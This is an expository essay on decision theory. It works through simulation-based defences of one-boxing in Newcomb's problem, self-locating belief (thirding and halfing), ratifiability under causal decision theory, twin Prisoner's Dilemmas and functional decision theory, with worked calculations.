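Neal could reply that 99% is an average over two groups. Someone who knows she wavers should expect the forecast about her to be no more accurate than a coin toss, while someone who knows her own settled opinion can work out what is in the box before she chooses. Neither faces a Newcomb problem as he defines it, since each knows something that changes how far she should trust the forecast. This is a fair defence of the claim that a near-perfect predictor in his strict sense would have to simulate the chooser. It doesn't extend to less accurate predictors, which can still make CDT and EDT disagree.

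Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, conceded this when an audience member suggested that a limited set of data would usually be enough. He had once written a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, and it was right 70% to 80% of the time. He couldn't beat it even though he knew how it worked, though one student held it to 50%. Such a predictor is too crude to contain a copy of anyone, so the simulation argument gives no reason to take one box against it.

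Another reader of Aaronson's blog suggested that the argument might undermine itself. If it became famous and everyone accepted it, the predictor would only have to check whether a participant knew the argument. It could then fill the box without simulating her, in which case she should take both boxes. But if people who accept the argument start reasoning this way, their acceptance no longer predicts what they do. The predictor has to follow their reasoning again to find out which of them will take both boxes.

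#### Consciousness

Even if the simulation is detailed, the argument works only if the participant could be the simulation. Neal assumes *functionalism*, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how its internal states interact with one another and with its surroundings, not on what it is made of. On this view, a good enough simulation of a person is conscious. Someone who rejects functionalism might think the simulation would be a "zombie", which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. She knows she isn't a zombie, so she knows she is the real participant. Neal thinks she should then treat the forecast like one based on categories, which in his view means taking both boxes.

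But she has to be very sure that the simulation isn't conscious. Suppose she knows that the predictor runs a simulation and gives only a 1% chance to its being conscious. Her credence that she is the simulation should then be between about 0.5% and 1%, depending on how she should assign self-locating beliefs when she is unsure how many observers there are. At 0.5%, one-boxing is still worth about $4,000 more than two-boxing. CDT recommends taking both boxes only if she is more than 99.8% confident that the simulation isn't conscious. Few philosophers of mind could honestly claim that much confidence about anything in their field.

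*Counterfactual quantum computation*, a way of inferring a computation's output without running it, might let a predictor learn what a simulated person would choose without creating a conscious copy of her. The method grew out of the Elitzur–Vaidman bomb tester, an imagined device that can check whether a bomb works without setting it off. Stuart (2020), in *Outside the Box*, reports on a thought experiment in which the physicist Patrick Hayden and his student Noah Shutty apply the method to Newcomb's problem. They conclude that the original paradox returns. A participant who knew that the predictor worked this way could be sure that she was real, and CDT would again advise her to take both boxes, even though the forecasts would be the same as an ordinary simulation's.

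One way to avoid depending on consciousness is to say that the agent should identify with the prediction whether or not it is conscious. Cooper and colleagues mention a possible justification, that whether an agent might be a given entity should depend only on how that entity behaves or functions. If something is certain to act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as an exact copy of herself. Aaronson's definition of "you" has much the same effect. Taken literally, this view goes too far, because a slip of paper with "one box" written on it also matches what a one-boxer does, and she shouldn't wonder whether she is the slip. A defender can require the match to hold across everything the agent might think or do, but something that meets that requirement is already close to a full simulation.

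### Whether the simulated person cares about the money

The simulated person never gets to spend the money. A reader commenting on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what she finds when she opens the box. Another suggested that the predictor might as well end the simulation at that point, since it already has the information it needs. If a chooser cares only about what happens to herself, her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation. She should therefore decide as if she were real, and Neal agrees that CDT will then tell her to take both boxes.

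He doubts that anyone would be so indifferent, because the simulated person has nearly the same thoughts as the real participant and is never sure that she isn't real. He also suspects that the attitude is incoherent. To have it, an agent must care about "me" as something separate from the people who resemble her. But who she is changes from minute to minute, so if she cared only about "me" in this sense, she would have no reason to care about her future self, and every decision is about the future.

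This last argument is weaker than the rest. An egoist can say that her future self will remember her present thoughts and carry out her plans, while the real participant will remember nothing from the simulation. The simulated and real participants share a past, but so would twins who had separated that morning, and a person can coherently put her own interests ahead of her twin's.

Neal's argument doesn't need her to care very much, though. Suppose that, if she is the simulation, she values a dollar for the real participant at a fraction c of what a dollar for herself would be worth if she were real. With equal credence in being either, taking one box is better when

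0.5 × c × $1,000,000 > 0.5 × $1,000

which means c greater than 0.001. A tenth of a cent's worth of concern for each dollar is enough, and most people feel more than that for a stranger.

His 2006 paper also offers a reply to a thorough egoist who doesn't care about copies of herself. The participant may have intended all along to give the money to charity. The charity receives the same amount whichever version of her is doing the thinking, so how she feels about the other version doesn't matter. Aaronson treats the participant's goal as part of the problem's description. When a reader argued that a simulator could change the contents of the boxes at any moment, he answered that the goal, even for someone inside a simulation, is to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world, where boxes obey the usual laws of physics.

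Neal sets aside the more worrying possibility that there is no real participant and someone is simulating the whole scenario for its own sake. The chooser could reasonably suspect this if such simulations were possible. But nobody would be paid whatever she chose, so the possibility favors neither choice. Her decision depends on how she divides the rest of her credence between being the real participant and being a simulation whose choice determines what goes into a real box.

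### Finding out which one you are

Suppose the predictor announces, "You are the real one." If the participant believes it, she knows that the box is already full or empty, so under CDT she should take both boxes. Whether she should believe it depends on what the simulated person hears.

Suppose the predictor tells the participant that she is real. If it also says this in the simulation, it is lying there, and the announcement is no evidence that she is real. If it tells only the real participant, it has simulated someone who heard no announcement. A follower of CDT would then take one box in the simulation and both boxes after hearing that she was real. She would leave with $1,001,000, and the prediction would be wrong. So a predictor that relies only on simulation can't honestly tell such people that they are real and still predict their choices accurately.

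The participant might not know whether a simulated participant would hear the announcement too. Let t be the chance that it would, and suppose that a real participant always hears it. If she initially thought she was equally likely to be real or simulated, then after hearing the announcement, the odds that she is the simulation are t to 1. The break-even odds are 1 to 1,000, so she should still take one box unless t is below 0.001.

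Detecting the simulation without help would have a similar effect. One of Aaronson's readers joked that he would assume he was the simulation and take one box, so that the real version of him could get the contents of both. Aaronson replied that the real version would also take only one box, and find a million dollars in it, because he is "the same" person. The reader's plan requires him to act differently in two situations that look exactly alike, but whatever convinces him to take one box inside the simulation will also convince him outside it.

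The plan would work if the two situations looked different. Suppose simulated rooms have a faint flicker that real rooms lack. CDT tells an agent who knows this to take one box when she sees the flicker and both when she doesn't, so the predictor will be wrong about her every time. If the predictor has an excellent record with people who would exploit a flicker, that is therefore good evidence that there isn't one.

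Her test would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose it identifies both real and simulated rooms correctly 99% of the time, and it reports that she is in a real one. She still has a 1% credence that she is in the simulation, and one-boxing is worth

0.01 × $1,000,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $9,010

more than two-boxing. CDT recommends taking both boxes only if the test is more than 99.9% reliable.

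A member of Aaronson's audience suggested that the participant could also beat the predictor by running the same simulation on her own machine, then doing the opposite of what it forecast. Aaronson agreed that this would work, but answered that she has no such machine. The problem seems to require that the predictor can run a simulation that the participant can't.

### Several unreliable simulations

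A predictor that can't copy a brain perfectly might run several simulations, each with different random details, and predict the majority choice. Neal shows that the chooser's best policy may then be to randomise.

Randomising is no help against a single simulation. As Aaronson calculates, if both versions of the participant take one box with probability p, the real one can expect 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) dollars, which is highest at p = 1. Now suppose that the predictor runs three simulations, and that all four versions of the participant take one box with the same probability p, independently of one another. The predictor fills the box if at least two simulations take one box, which has probability

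q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The real participant's expected winnings are 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). To find the maximum, Neal sets the derivative to zero:

6,000,000 × p(1 − p) − 1,000 = 0

This gives p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, and the solution that maximises her winnings is p ≈ 0.99983. She should take both boxes about one time in 6,000. Her expected winnings are then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than she would get by always taking one box.

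The eight cents come from the majority vote. A one-in-6,000 chance of getting the extra $1,000 is worth about 17 cents. The box is empty only if at least two of the three simulations go wrong, which happens about once in 12 million times and costs about 8 cents on average.

CDT can lead to the same policy from the inside. Each version of the participant has a 1/4 chance of being real and a 3/4 chance of being one of the simulations. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two are split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The gain from taking one box instead of two is therefore

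−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

This is zero at the same value of p, so she has no reason to regret either result of her randomising. The policy is also stable. If she considers a slightly higher p, the gain becomes negative, which gives her a reason to lower p, and the reverse holds for a slightly lower p.

Neal's causal argument treats the real and simulated participants as separate people who happen to reason alike. He uses the eight-cent gain to reject an argument for taking one box, which holds that they are a single person who must make a single choice. If that were so, the real participant could never gain the eight cents, which come from taking both boxes while most of the simulations take one.

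Separate people can also get stuck taking both boxes. If p is zero, the formula gives −$250. A participant who is certain that every other version of her will take both boxes can't change the majority by herself, so CDT recommends that she take both as well, and the real one gets $1,000. A chance of just over one in 6,000 that each of the others takes one box is enough to make one-boxing better. This can't happen with a single simulation, because a participant who might be that simulation has a reason to take one box however pessimistic she is about the other version of herself.

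## Twins who decide only partly alike

An agent's choice often correlates with the behaviour of things that don't simulate her. For example, a sister who thinks much as she does will often choose the same way without imagining her in detail. Cooper and colleagues ask whether we can redescribe all such cases as if someone were simulating the agent. If we can, the agent could suppose that she might be one of her sister's simulations, and the argument of the previous section would apply to the sister too.

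### A coin flip between guessing and simulating

A predictor that is right 75% of the time could work by tossing a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability one half, whatever the agent is like. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates her and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. A one-boxer then finds the million with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and a two-boxer finds it with probability 0.25.

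The agent doesn't know how the coin landed. After heads she faces the boxes once, for real. After tails she faces them twice, once in the simulation and once for real, and can't tell which is which. Her situation has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) presented to philosophers. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. The problem is to say how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

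*Halfers* say one half. Beauty knew she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so waking gives her no evidence about it. *Thirders*, including Elga, say one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes the controversy as still unsettled. Applied to the boxes, the two views give these credences:

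| | Real, after heads | Real, after tails | Simulation, after tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

As before, under CDT, one-boxing is $1,000,000 better if she is the simulation and $1,000 worse if she is real. Its expected advantage is $249,250 for a halfer and about $332,667 for a thirder, so both take one box.

With other prizes they can disagree. Suppose the transparent box holds $400,000. The ex ante optimal policy is still to take one box, which brings $750,000 on average, compared with $650,000 for taking both. For a thirder who follows CDT, one-boxing is better by

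1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 ≈ $66,667

For a halfer who follows CDT, it is worse:

1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000

### Why causal decision theory goes with thirding

The thirder's success here is an instance of a theorem in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). Their main example is an absentminded driver going home from a bar. She has to turn off at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to her. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If she passes both, she spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and she can't remember whether she has already passed one.

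Let her policy be to drive on with probability p at any exit she reaches. Its expected value is

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Now suppose she has adopted this policy and reaches an exit. She always reaches the first exit but reaches the second on only two thirds of her trips, so a thirder's credence that she is at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. CDT evaluates what she does now while assuming that she follows her policy at the other exit:

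Turn off: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Drive on: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equal, so she has no reason to abandon the policy. Such a policy is *ratifiable*, meaning it still looks best once the agent is sure she has adopted it.

A halfer splits the probability of each complete trip evenly among the exits it includes, so her credence that she is at the first exit is 2/3. Driving on is then worth 5/3 and turning off 4/3, so under CDT she would abandon the best policy.

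To see why thirding works, consider what happens if the driver makes p slightly higher. Her behaviour changes a little at each exit. For a small enough change, the total effect is the sum of the effects at the two exits, each multiplied by how often she reaches that exit. CDT with thirding adds up the same effects with the same weights, then divides by the average number of exits she reaches, which is 1 + p. The advantage of driving on is therefore

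U′(p) / (1 + p) = (4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

where U′(p) is the slope of U. When the best policy is a mixture, the slope there is zero, so there is nothing to gain by departing from it. When the best policy is to do one thing for certain, the slope can't favour the alternative. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable in this sense, provided the agent's own decisions are the only things that depend on her policy. So although CDT supposes a change in one act at a time, thirding beliefs make it test small changes in the whole policy.

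Piccione and Rubinstein point out that someone with halfer-like beliefs is open to a kind of money pump, but this doesn't show that thirding is the correct view about Beauty. Suppose she is offered a bet at every waking that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer who follows CDT accepts each time, but after tails she loses twice, so she loses 45 cents on average. A halfer who follows EDT can decline, because she takes accepting now as evidence that she accepts at every waking, which gives her equal chances of winning $1.10 or losing $2.

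EDT can go wrong with thirding, too. If the driver assumes that she will do the same thing at the other exit as she does now, thirding leads her to turn off with probability 5/9, which is worth only about 1.19. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) accordingly studies CDT paired with thirding and EDT paired with a form of halfing. Good results from a pair are evidence about the combination and don't show whether thirding or halfing is right by itself.

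### A majority of three simulations

Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem covers only exact copies of the agent. To cover other cases, Cooper and colleagues use a *dependence function*, which gives the behaviour of another part of the world for each policy the agent might have. For the 75% accurate predictor, this function is the straight line 0.25 + 0.5q, where q is the agent's probability of taking one box.

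They then describe twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Each can cooperate with her sister by staying silent or defect by testifying against her. Theodora decides twice, with a drug between the two occasions that stops her forming new memories, and she counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea's payoffs are:

| | Theodora stays silent both times | Theodora testifies at least once |
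| --- | --- | --- |
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Whatever Theodora does, cooperating costs Dorothea 2. But Theodora reasons in a similar way, so Dorothea takes her own policy as evidence about Theodora's. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

F rises from 1/6 at p = 0, through 1/2 at p = 1/2, to 5/6 at p = 1. Theodora is therefore more indecisive than Dorothea and may choose either option even when Dorothea is certain what to do.

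Nothing in this story involves a simulation, but Theodora behaves exactly as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, looked at what most of them did, and copied the majority with probability 5/6. The probability that at least two of the three cooperate is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. Theodora's probability of cooperating is then

5/6 × (3p² − 2p³) + 1/6 × (1 − 3p² + 2p³) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

which is F(p). She does this on two occasions, so there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Under thirding, Dorothea has a credence of 1/7 in being the real one and 6/7 in being a simulation.

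If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations on that occasion are split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating on that occasion by 2/3. This benefits Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, which has probability F(p), and the benefit is 3. CDT's advantage for cooperating is therefore

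6/7 × 2p(1 − p) × 2/3 × F(p) × 3 − 1/7 × 2 = [24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2] / 7

This is again the slope of the ex ante expected utility, 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², divided by the number of places where Dorothea might be. It is zero at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88. At p = 0 it is negative, so defecting for certain is ratifiable too.

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Theodora's chance each time | Dorothea's expected utility | Ratifiable? |
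| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68 (the lowest possible) | Yes |
| 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19 (the highest possible) | Yes |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.08 | No |

CDT permits the best policy, but it also permits the worst, which is to cooperate with probability 0.36. The worst policy is at least unstable, because CDT favours cooperating more if Dorothea's chance of cooperating is slightly above 0.36, and defecting if it is slightly below. She would therefore move away from 0.36 if she revised her policy gradually. But if she starts out expecting to defect, she gets stuck defecting, as participants can when Neal's predictor takes a majority vote.

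### Which dependence functions have an exact model

Suppose Theodora runs N simulations and cooperates with probability g(k) when k of them cooperate. Her dependence function is then

F(p) = Σ g(k) × C(N, k) × pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where k runs from 0 to N and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k simulations out of N. In the example above, N is 3, g(0) and g(1) are 1/6, and g(2) and g(3) are 5/6.

Any function of this form is a polynomial in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients, and so is 1 − F(p), the probability of defecting. Cooper and colleagues prove the converse, so a dependence function has an exact model with N simulations if and only if we can write both F(p) and 1 − F(p) as such polynomials of degree at most N. When there are only two actions, some number of simulations is enough if and only if F is a polynomial that is always 0, always 1, or strictly between 0 and 1 whenever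 p is.

The function 4p(1 − p) fails this test because it reaches 1 at p = 1/2. It describes someone who cooperates for certain when the agent tosses a fair coin and never cooperates when the agent is sure what to do. Since F(0) = 0, any model of her must defect when all N simulations defect. But at p = 1/2 all of them defect with probability 1/2ᴺ, so the model would sometimes defect when it should cooperate for certain, however large N is.

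### Dependence that simulations can only approximate

In another version of the twins' story, Dorothea takes a medicine that has a 20% chance of confusing her, in which case she chooses at random. If she would cooperate with probability p when clear-headed, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects Theodora to stay silent on *both* occasions with this same overall probability. The two occasions are independent, so on each one Theodora cooperates with probability

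F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1)

Dorothea's ex ante expected utility is now 2 + (0.8p + 0.1), so the best policy is to cooperate for certain. But a square root isn't a polynomial, so no finite number of simulations can reproduce F exactly.

Simulations can come as close as we like, however. Let Theodora run N of them on each occasion and write r for the fraction that cooperate. She then cooperates with probability √(0.8r + 0.1). As N grows, r gets closer to p, and her behaviour gets closer to F. Cooper and colleagues prove that this method works for every continuous dependence function, meaning one without jumps. In symbols, if F_N is the dependence function of the model with N simulations, then

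max over p of |F_N(p) − F(p)| → 0 as N → ∞

The models' ex ante optimal policies also approach those of the original problem, and each of these policies is ratifiable in its model. In this example, CDT assigns cooperating an advantage of about 0.8/(2N + 1), so for large enough N the only ratifiable policy is to cooperate with certainty.

The limit result is weak in some problems because approximations with many tiny wiggles can create flat spots almost anywhere on the curve, making any policy the limit of ratifiable ones. The ex ante optimal policies still have an advantage, because ratifiable policies approach them under *every* sequence of approximations.

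#### Generalised Generalised Thirding

CDT uses only the slope of the expected utility at the policy the agent expects to follow, so a model doesn't have to match F everywhere. Cooper and colleagues use this to define self-locating beliefs without mentioning simulations. They call the method *Generalised Generalised Thirding* (GGT), because "Generalised Thirding" already names the extension of thirding from Beauty to other problems. GGT applies whenever F is differentiable, meaning it has a well-defined slope everywhere.

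With two actions, GGT gives each dependent part of the world a weight ρ and two probabilities, c and d. These are the chances that this part cooperates if the agent "is" that part and cooperates or defects. They must satisfy

F(p) = p × c + (1 − p) × d

F′(p) = ρ × (c − d)

The agent's credence in being at a particular point is then proportional to ρ times the expected number of times that point occurs. For an exact copy of the agent, ρ can be 1, which gives ordinary thirding.

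In the square-root case, we can give Theodora a weight of 2 on each of her two occasions. The clear-headed Dorothea has a weight of 1 and exists with probability 0.8. Dorothea's credence in being herself is therefore 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 2) = 1/6, and her credence in being Theodora is 5/6. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.6 to Dorothea. If she is herself, it costs her 2. The advantage of cooperating is

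5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6

whatever her policy is, so CDT recommends cooperating for certain, as it should.

Cooper and colleagues' main theorem is that, for any differentiable dependence function, a policy is ratifiable under CDT with GGT exactly when no small move towards any single action would raise ex ante expected utility. With two actions, this means the slope U′(p) is zero if 0 < p < 1, at most zero if p = 0, and at least zero if p = 1. Every ex ante optimal policy meets this condition.

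#### What the credences mean

The theorem is compatible with a wide range of credences for Dorothea. In the square-root case, her credence in being herself is 1/6 with the weights above, but 1/3 if we instead match the slope at p = 1 with a single simulation on each occasion. In the models with ever more simulations, it shrinks towards zero. The 1/7 in the earlier example would have been 1/9 if Theodora had run a fourth simulation each time and ignored it. The recommendation is the same in each case, because when Dorothea thinks she is more likely to be part of Theodora, she also thinks her choice has less influence there.

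This is a problem for anyone who thinks self-locating beliefs should follow from the evidence about which observers exist. Dorothea couldn't learn from any observation whether 1/3 or 1/6 is correct, since Theodora contains no simulations to count. Cooper and colleagues have shown, as they set out to do, that CDT permits the best policy under some beliefs, but they haven't shown that Dorothea has a reason to hold those beliefs apart from the good results. A causal theorist who thinks that Theodora is simply another person can still say that Dorothea should defect.

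### Where the method falls short

Even someone who accepts these beliefs might settle on a bad policy, because CDT evaluates only small changes. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) notes that CDT's estimates can be unreasonable for large changes. Suppose the absentminded driver expects to turn off at every exit. She then knows she is at the first one, and CDT's estimate of the value of driving on is 4, since she expects to turn off at the second. But she can't plan to act differently at two exits that look the same to her, and no policy available to her is worth more than 4/3.

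Finding the best policy can also be much harder than finding one that CDT permits. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that finding an ex ante optimal policy is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method solves every case unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. In their experiments on 61 problems with forgetful agents, a commercial solver that looks for the best policy failed on all but tiny problems. Methods that search only for policies CDT permits could handle much larger problems, but they can stop at a policy that isn't the best.

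The results also assume that the copies randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates her and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If she and the simulation can toss separate coins, she should choose a box at random, which gains her 50 cents on average. If their coins always match, any box she takes will be empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But that policy isn't ratifiable, because if she expects to take neither, each box has an even chance of holding $3, and CDT recommends paying $1 for one of them.

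A dependence function with a jump can defeat the method entirely. Suppose a demon gave the agent a bottle of wine yesterday, and poisoned it if it predicted *any* positive probability that she would drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. With p as her chance of drinking, the demon's dependence function is

F(p) = 0 if p = 0, and F(p) = 1 if p > 0

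The ex ante optimal policy is never to drink. But an agent who is sure she will follow it can infer that the wine is safe. If she is the real agent, drinking is better by 1. If she is the demon's prediction, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway. So as long as she has any credence in being the real agent, CDT recommends drinking.

Cooper and colleagues prove that she cannot avoid this by adjusting her self-locating beliefs if she meets two modest requirements. First, she must give some credence to being any exact copy of herself that has a chance of existing, and regard her choice as making a difference to what that copy does. Second, she must give no credence to situations that have no chance of occurring. The second requirement stops her from believing that the wine in front of her might be poisoned even though she is certain never to drink.

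Unlike a predictor working from sample runs, the demon can detect a tiny chance that the agent will drink. If that chance were one in a billion, she would almost certainly refuse the wine in all of a thousand simulations. To detect so small a chance reliably, the demon would have to read the probability directly from her brain or program. Cooper and colleagues consider whether an agent facing a predictor that reads probabilities should suppose that it applies F directly to whatever she does now. They reject the idea after finding a case where it makes the ex ante optimal policy unratifiable, even though four ordinary simulations would reproduce that predictor's behaviour exactly.

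## Two copies of one program

Dorothea and Theodora think alike only up to a point. Suppose instead that two agents run exactly the same program on exactly the same inputs. They sit in separate rooms, can't communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. Each knows that the other reasons just as she does, and each cares only about her own winnings. *Functional Decision Theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives each of them these payoffs:

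| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with "the twin cooperates" in place of "the box is full". David Lewis argued in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma of this sort is a Newcomb problem. Nobody has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on a process that could be used to predict the choice. Lewis's ideal predictor was a replica of the chooser. Two prisoners who think alike are in effect replicas of each other, so each fills the role of the other's predictor.

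CDT and EDT disagree here as they did about the boxes. CDT holds fixed the probability that the twin cooperates, and defecting is $1,000 better whatever that probability is. Both twins therefore defect, and each gets $1,000. Under EDT, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, because each act is conclusive evidence that the twin does the same. If a fault makes the twin's machine do the opposite 1% of the time, these values become $990,000 and $11,000, as they were for a 99% accurate predictor.

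CDT recommends taking one box against a simulator because the participant might be the simulation, whose choice determines what goes in the box for somebody she cares about. That argument doesn't apply to the twins, because both are real and each receives only her own winnings. An agent who can't tell which twin she is still knows that cooperating will cost her $1,000.

A twin who follows CDT would cooperate if she cared enough about her sister. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, who thinks that purely selfish twins should defect, recommends building agents like this instead of changing the decision theory. Cooperating costs an agent $1,000 and makes her twin $1,000,000 richer, whatever the twin does. So she will cooperate if she values a dollar for her twin at more than a tenth of a cent for herself. But this changes the twins' goals, and doesn't tell us what two selfish twins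 should do.

### Choosing the output of a function

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends cooperating without appealing to sympathy. The agent treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function that both machines compute. She asks what would happen if this function gave a different output on these inputs. Both twins would defect if it output "defect", and she would get $1,000, whereas she would get $1,000,000 if it output "cooperate", because both would cooperate.

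Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) explains the underlying idea with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both are about to display the answer to 678 × 987 at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them. An observer has inspected every transistor in both but hasn't worked out the answer. She has heard that it is either 669,186 or 669,168 and thinks these equally likely.

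If the calculators were dice, inspecting them completely would leave their results independent of each other. The observer would then give a probability of 1/4 to the Mongolian calculator showing 669,186 and the one on Neptune showing 669,168. But of course she thinks that this almost certainly won't happen. Her uncertainty is about arithmetic, and no further inspection of the machines would remove it unless she did the multiplication. To represent what she believes, Yudkowsky adds a variable for the result of the calculation, with an arrow to each screen:

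Mongolian display ← result of 678 × 987 → display on Neptune

The arrows describe how her beliefs about the two displays are related. He doesn't mean that a number physically moves the electrons.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively. A coincidence doesn't count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

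To compare the formulas, let P be the agent's beliefs, G her diagram of what depends on what, x what she has observed, V the value of the outcome, and E expected value.

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[V | do(act = a), x]

FDT: choose the act a with the highest E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

CDT intervenes on a physical event, the movement of her body. FDT intervenes on a variable that represents what the decision function outputs when it receives her beliefs, her diagram and her observations. For the twins, the diagram is:

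twin's act ← output of FDT(P, G, x) → own act

Setting the output to "cooperate" changes both acts, which together determine the payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast takes the place of the twin's act, because an accurate predictor has a model of the agent's decision function.

FDT appears inside its own formula, but the definition isn't viciously circular. The agent needs a variable that stands for the output but doesn't need to know its value in advance. A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how a program can contain and use an accurate description of itself.

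#### How the theory differs from EDT

FDT agrees with EDT about the twins and with CDT about correlations that come from a gene. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, discuss a would-be assassin deciding whether to shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10, missing him −30, and not shooting 0. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, while 10% of those without it shoot and always hit.

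Two thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion, so EDT values shooting at

2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10 ≈ −16.7

and recommends not shooting. For FDT, the lesion can't affect what a mathematical function outputs, any more than it could affect the product of 678 and 987. It can affect which program a person runs, and so whether FDT's output controls her act at all. Soares and Levinstein consider a version in which FDT is in control equally often with and without the lesion. Whenever it is in control, shooting is worth

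0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

so FDT recommends shooting. They acknowledge that other ways of filling in the story can give other answers. If FDT controlled only the people with the lesion, for instance, it should tell them not to shoot.

EDT can also keep an agent in a bad habit. *Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent who can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she nearly always takes the $1. Taking the $100 is then a sign that a ray has hit her, so its value under EDT is −$900, and she takes the $1 again. She takes it because she expected to, much as Dorothea could get stuck defecting because she expected to defect. Under FDT, setting the function's output to "take $100" leaves the chance of a cosmic ray tiny, so she takes the $100. A defender of EDT can reply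 that an agent who started out expecting to take the $100 would take it. But that makes EDT's recommendation depend on what she expected to do, which seems wrong when the choice is so easy.

#### Where the theory came from

In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher argued that an agent can sensibly act for the sake of something that her act doesn't cause. In his timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky put this kind of reasoning into diagrams. He proposed that an agent should represent her own decision as the output of an abstract computation, just as she would represent the calculators' answers. He imagined Andy, a human mind running on a computer, and a predictor that simulates him by running an exact copy. Barring a hardware fault, the forecast must match Andy's choice, just as the two calculators must give the same product.

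The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. Soares and Levinstein describe his view as a very non-standard version of causal decision theory. They say their own theory generalises Wei Dai's 2009 "updateless" decision theory and succeeds Yudkowsky's.

In the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) present a case in which they think the best act is causally dominated. The details are in the earlier conference paper (Soares and Levinstein). Death has predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will go there. If she is somewhere else, she lives forever, which is worth $1,000 to her. She can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk with the gods. She values that conversation at $1,501.

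| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is going, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, so every standard version of CDT rules out climbing. If she follows CDT, she dies in one of the cities with nothing. EDT and FDT both recommend climbing Olympus, where she dies $500 better off. This is a good case against the rule that one should never choose a causally dominated act. But Spencer and Wells also rejected that rule, because of their two-button example, and still endorsed taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So one can agree that she should climb Olympus without accepting that Death's location depends on what a function outputs.

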